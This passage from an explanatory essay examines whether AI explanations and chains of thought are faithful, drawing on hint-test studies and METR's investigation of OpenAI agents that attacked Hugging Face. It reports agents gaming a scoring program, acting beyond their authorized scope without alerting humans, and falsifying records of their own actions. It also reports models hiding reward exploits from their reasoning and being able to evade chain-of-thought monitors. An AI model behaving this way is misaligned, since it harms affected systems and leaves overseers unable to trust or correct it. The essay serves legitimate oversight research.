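People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better on the questions than ChatGPT-5 itself. The experiment can't establish synergy because nobody answered the questions without the AI, but the result is still one of the best for explanations in this field.

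Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability may explain it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so readers can compare each step of the explanation with the text and may notice where it goes wrong. A verbal description of a visual pattern is probably harder to check. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

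However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions, so better explanations, as well as the type of task, could account for the result. Even in the most successful group, people corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

### The same verdict in three tones

In many decisions, people can check much less than they can in a logic question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. For each student, participants saw 12 facts, such as weekly study time and number of absences. They also saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter of participants saw no explanation of the prediction, and the rest saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive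 style.

To produce the three styles, the researchers changed only the last instruction to GPT-4o. Its verdict was the same in all three styles for 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases, and the experiment used only cases where the verdicts matched. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore make an explanation more or less forceful without changing the prediction. This is a concern when the explanation comes from a company that benefits from being believed.

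The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the predictions (p = 0.03). Only people who saw neutral explanations followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw none, although the researchers had expected the most persuasive explanations to have the strongest effect. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated language, which may have put people off. Readers who distrust only exaggerated explanations could therefore still be influenced by neutral ones.

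People might have gained by following GPT-4o more, since it was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, but an unplanned analysis found that much of the increase in following it came from cases where its prediction was wrong. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which Berger and colleagues thought might make explanations more useful. This feedback didn't produce a measurable benefit here, although 20 cases may be too few for people to learn which explanations to distrust.

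GPT-4o was already an old model when these results appeared. The researchers generated explanations with newer models and found them similar to GPT-4o's. They do not expect very different results, but they haven't tested the newer explanations on people.

### Reading the explanation or the evidence

If explanations help mainly when people can check them, a system could also show the material needed for checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 crowd workers, who each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. A language model had judged each claim true or false based on two documents, and workers saw its verdict and how certain it was. They could click to open either document before deciding whether to use the verdict or recommend more research.

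One version of the system explained the verdict, another explained the model's uncertainty, and a third only restated the verdict and the certainty score. The researchers also varied whether the model was right and how certain it was.

Workers overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may not seem flawed. The more workers trusted the system, the more they used its explanations and the less they relied on the documents. The workers most likely to accept a mistake may therefore be the least likely to check the documents for evidence against it.

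Workers favoured the documents even though the researchers had designed the task to draw attention to the AI, which makes the preference for evidence more convincing. In early trials with five people, participants often read the documents and paid little attention to the model's output, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked whether to use the model's verdict instead of whether the claim was true.

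In everyday use, people may look at the evidence less. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Workers in their own study could open two relevant, preselected documents with one click. The sources of these documents were not named, but many workers tried to guess how reliable they were, so a real system should probably name its sources.

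The explanations of uncertainty relied only partly on the model's own account. A separate procedure first found passages that agreed or conflicted with each other and that affected the model's certainty. The model then described their effect on its certainty. Basing the explanation on a measurement should make it more faithful than one the model writes freely. But the researchers corrected some explanations that left out the passages or the certainty score, so a fully automatic system might do worse.

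Documents with evidence about a claim help a fact-checker judge whether it is true. But someone who wants to challenge a decision or audit a system may need to know why the model reached its verdict, and even perfect evidence about the claim would not explain that.

### Adding a hint to test the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. Suppose the bank submits our applicant's form to a language model, which recommends approval. The bank then resubmits the form with one extra line, "A colleague thinks we should refuse", and the model recommends refusal. If its reasoning now discusses only the missed payment, it is unfaithful because it leaves out the colleague's comment, which changed the recommendation.

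Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The hints reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

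The explanations were often sensible. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen" (outside the penalty area). Without the hint, the model explained that such shots are part of football and answered correctly. When the hint pointed to the wrong option, it wrote that the phrase probably came from another sport. A reader who knew little about football would have had no reason to doubt the second explanation.

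Newer "reasoning models" learn to write long chains of thought before answering, so their reasoning might be more complete. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it.

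To calculate such a rate, researchers have to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose at first. With the hints, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to one of the other two. Those 10 changes, split between two options, suggest that about five answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance, so the hints probably caused about 25 of the 30 changes. If the reasoning mentions the hint in six of those 30 cases, the rate is 6 / 25, or 24%, instead of 6 / 30, or 20%.

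Anthropic's researchers trained a model in six settings, each with a planted flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings the exploit was mentioned in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. An auditor who found no mention of the exploit in the reasoning could not safely conclude that the model hadn't used it.

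These tests may make written reasoning look less informative than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing about it. If a task has so many steps that a model can't complete it without writing down intermediate results, the written reasoning has to contain at least part of what determines the outcome. But reasoning that mentions a hint may still leave out other influences that nobody tested for. The measures also need checking, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for examining how reliable existing ones are.

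Our loan applicant could not run such a test because they see only one verdict. An auditor with access to the model could submit many pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as a foreign-sounding name, and check whether the verdict and the reasons change together. The CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", and a paragraph written by the model is poor evidence of that procedure without such tests.

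### Recorded reasoning after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that work on long tasks by themselves, running commands and reading the results. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

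The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents wrote their reasoning while they worked, so it was more like notes made during an event than a justification written afterward.

Investigators wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring program in their reasoning, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have more than one of these motives.

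The reasoning also suggested that the agents were not simply confused about what they were allowed to do. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent decided not to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

An agent's reasoning can be good evidence about its behaviour even when that reasoning is wrong about the world. The agents wrote that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the mistaken assumption helps explain why the agents put so much effort into deceiving the program. Developers can try to correct that assumption, and they can also act on the discovery that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

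METR did not assume these records were accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had created false entries about their own actions. The entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler changes. Agents did not seem inclined to alter their recorded reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possible reason it mentions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. Such training could reward a model for reasoning that looks good to whoever checks it.

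Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators could not read all of the rest. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes, including reporting differences between two datasets that did not exist, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of lying, but could not be confident that it would have noticed one.

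OpenAI also limited what the public could see by allowing METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased many other passages. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. Readers still have to trust METR's selection, but they have more reason to do so than they would with an account written by OpenAI alone.

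The limitations that METR describes mainly concern missing records, altered records and unreliable analysis. A complete and unaltered chain of thought could still be unfaithful, as the hint tests show. The best protection is to compare the reasoning with what the agents did, and here much of the evidence is consistent with the reasoning. Before the attack, most of the agents' messages were about projects to deceive the scoring program, which fits the motive in their reasoning. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have stopped running.

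This kind of agreement supports a general account of what the agents were trying to do, but it is weaker evidence about any single agent's motive, especially if nobody read that agent's full transcript. The percentages deserve particular caution because they rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications, which the investigators had no time to check carefully.

### A newer model with less informative reasoning

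Future investigators may learn less from such records. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. It is a more practical standard than complete faithfulness, since reasoning can omit some influences and still reveal a plan to break the rules.

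OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could avoid detection by the systems that check their reasoning. But the evidence came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to do so, and those tests don't show how often it would without being told. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the idea that a model has to write down more of its reasoning when a task is difficult.

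OpenAI still describes monitorable reasoning as a central goal of its research. According to Gizmodo, the company said it would release the model with extra monitoring of its chain of thought, to detect and contain harmful actions quickly. More monitoring could catch signs that a single check would miss, but it cannot recover information the model never wrote down.

OpenAI also points to tests of behaviour, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Such tests are valuable because they don't depend on the model's account of itself, but they cover only the situations the testers thought to create. After an incident, investigators would also need a record of the agents' actions, stored where the agents could not change it. With that record and the messages, METR could still have worked out much of what the agents did to Hugging Face,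 but it would have had far less evidence about whether they knew they were exceeding their task.
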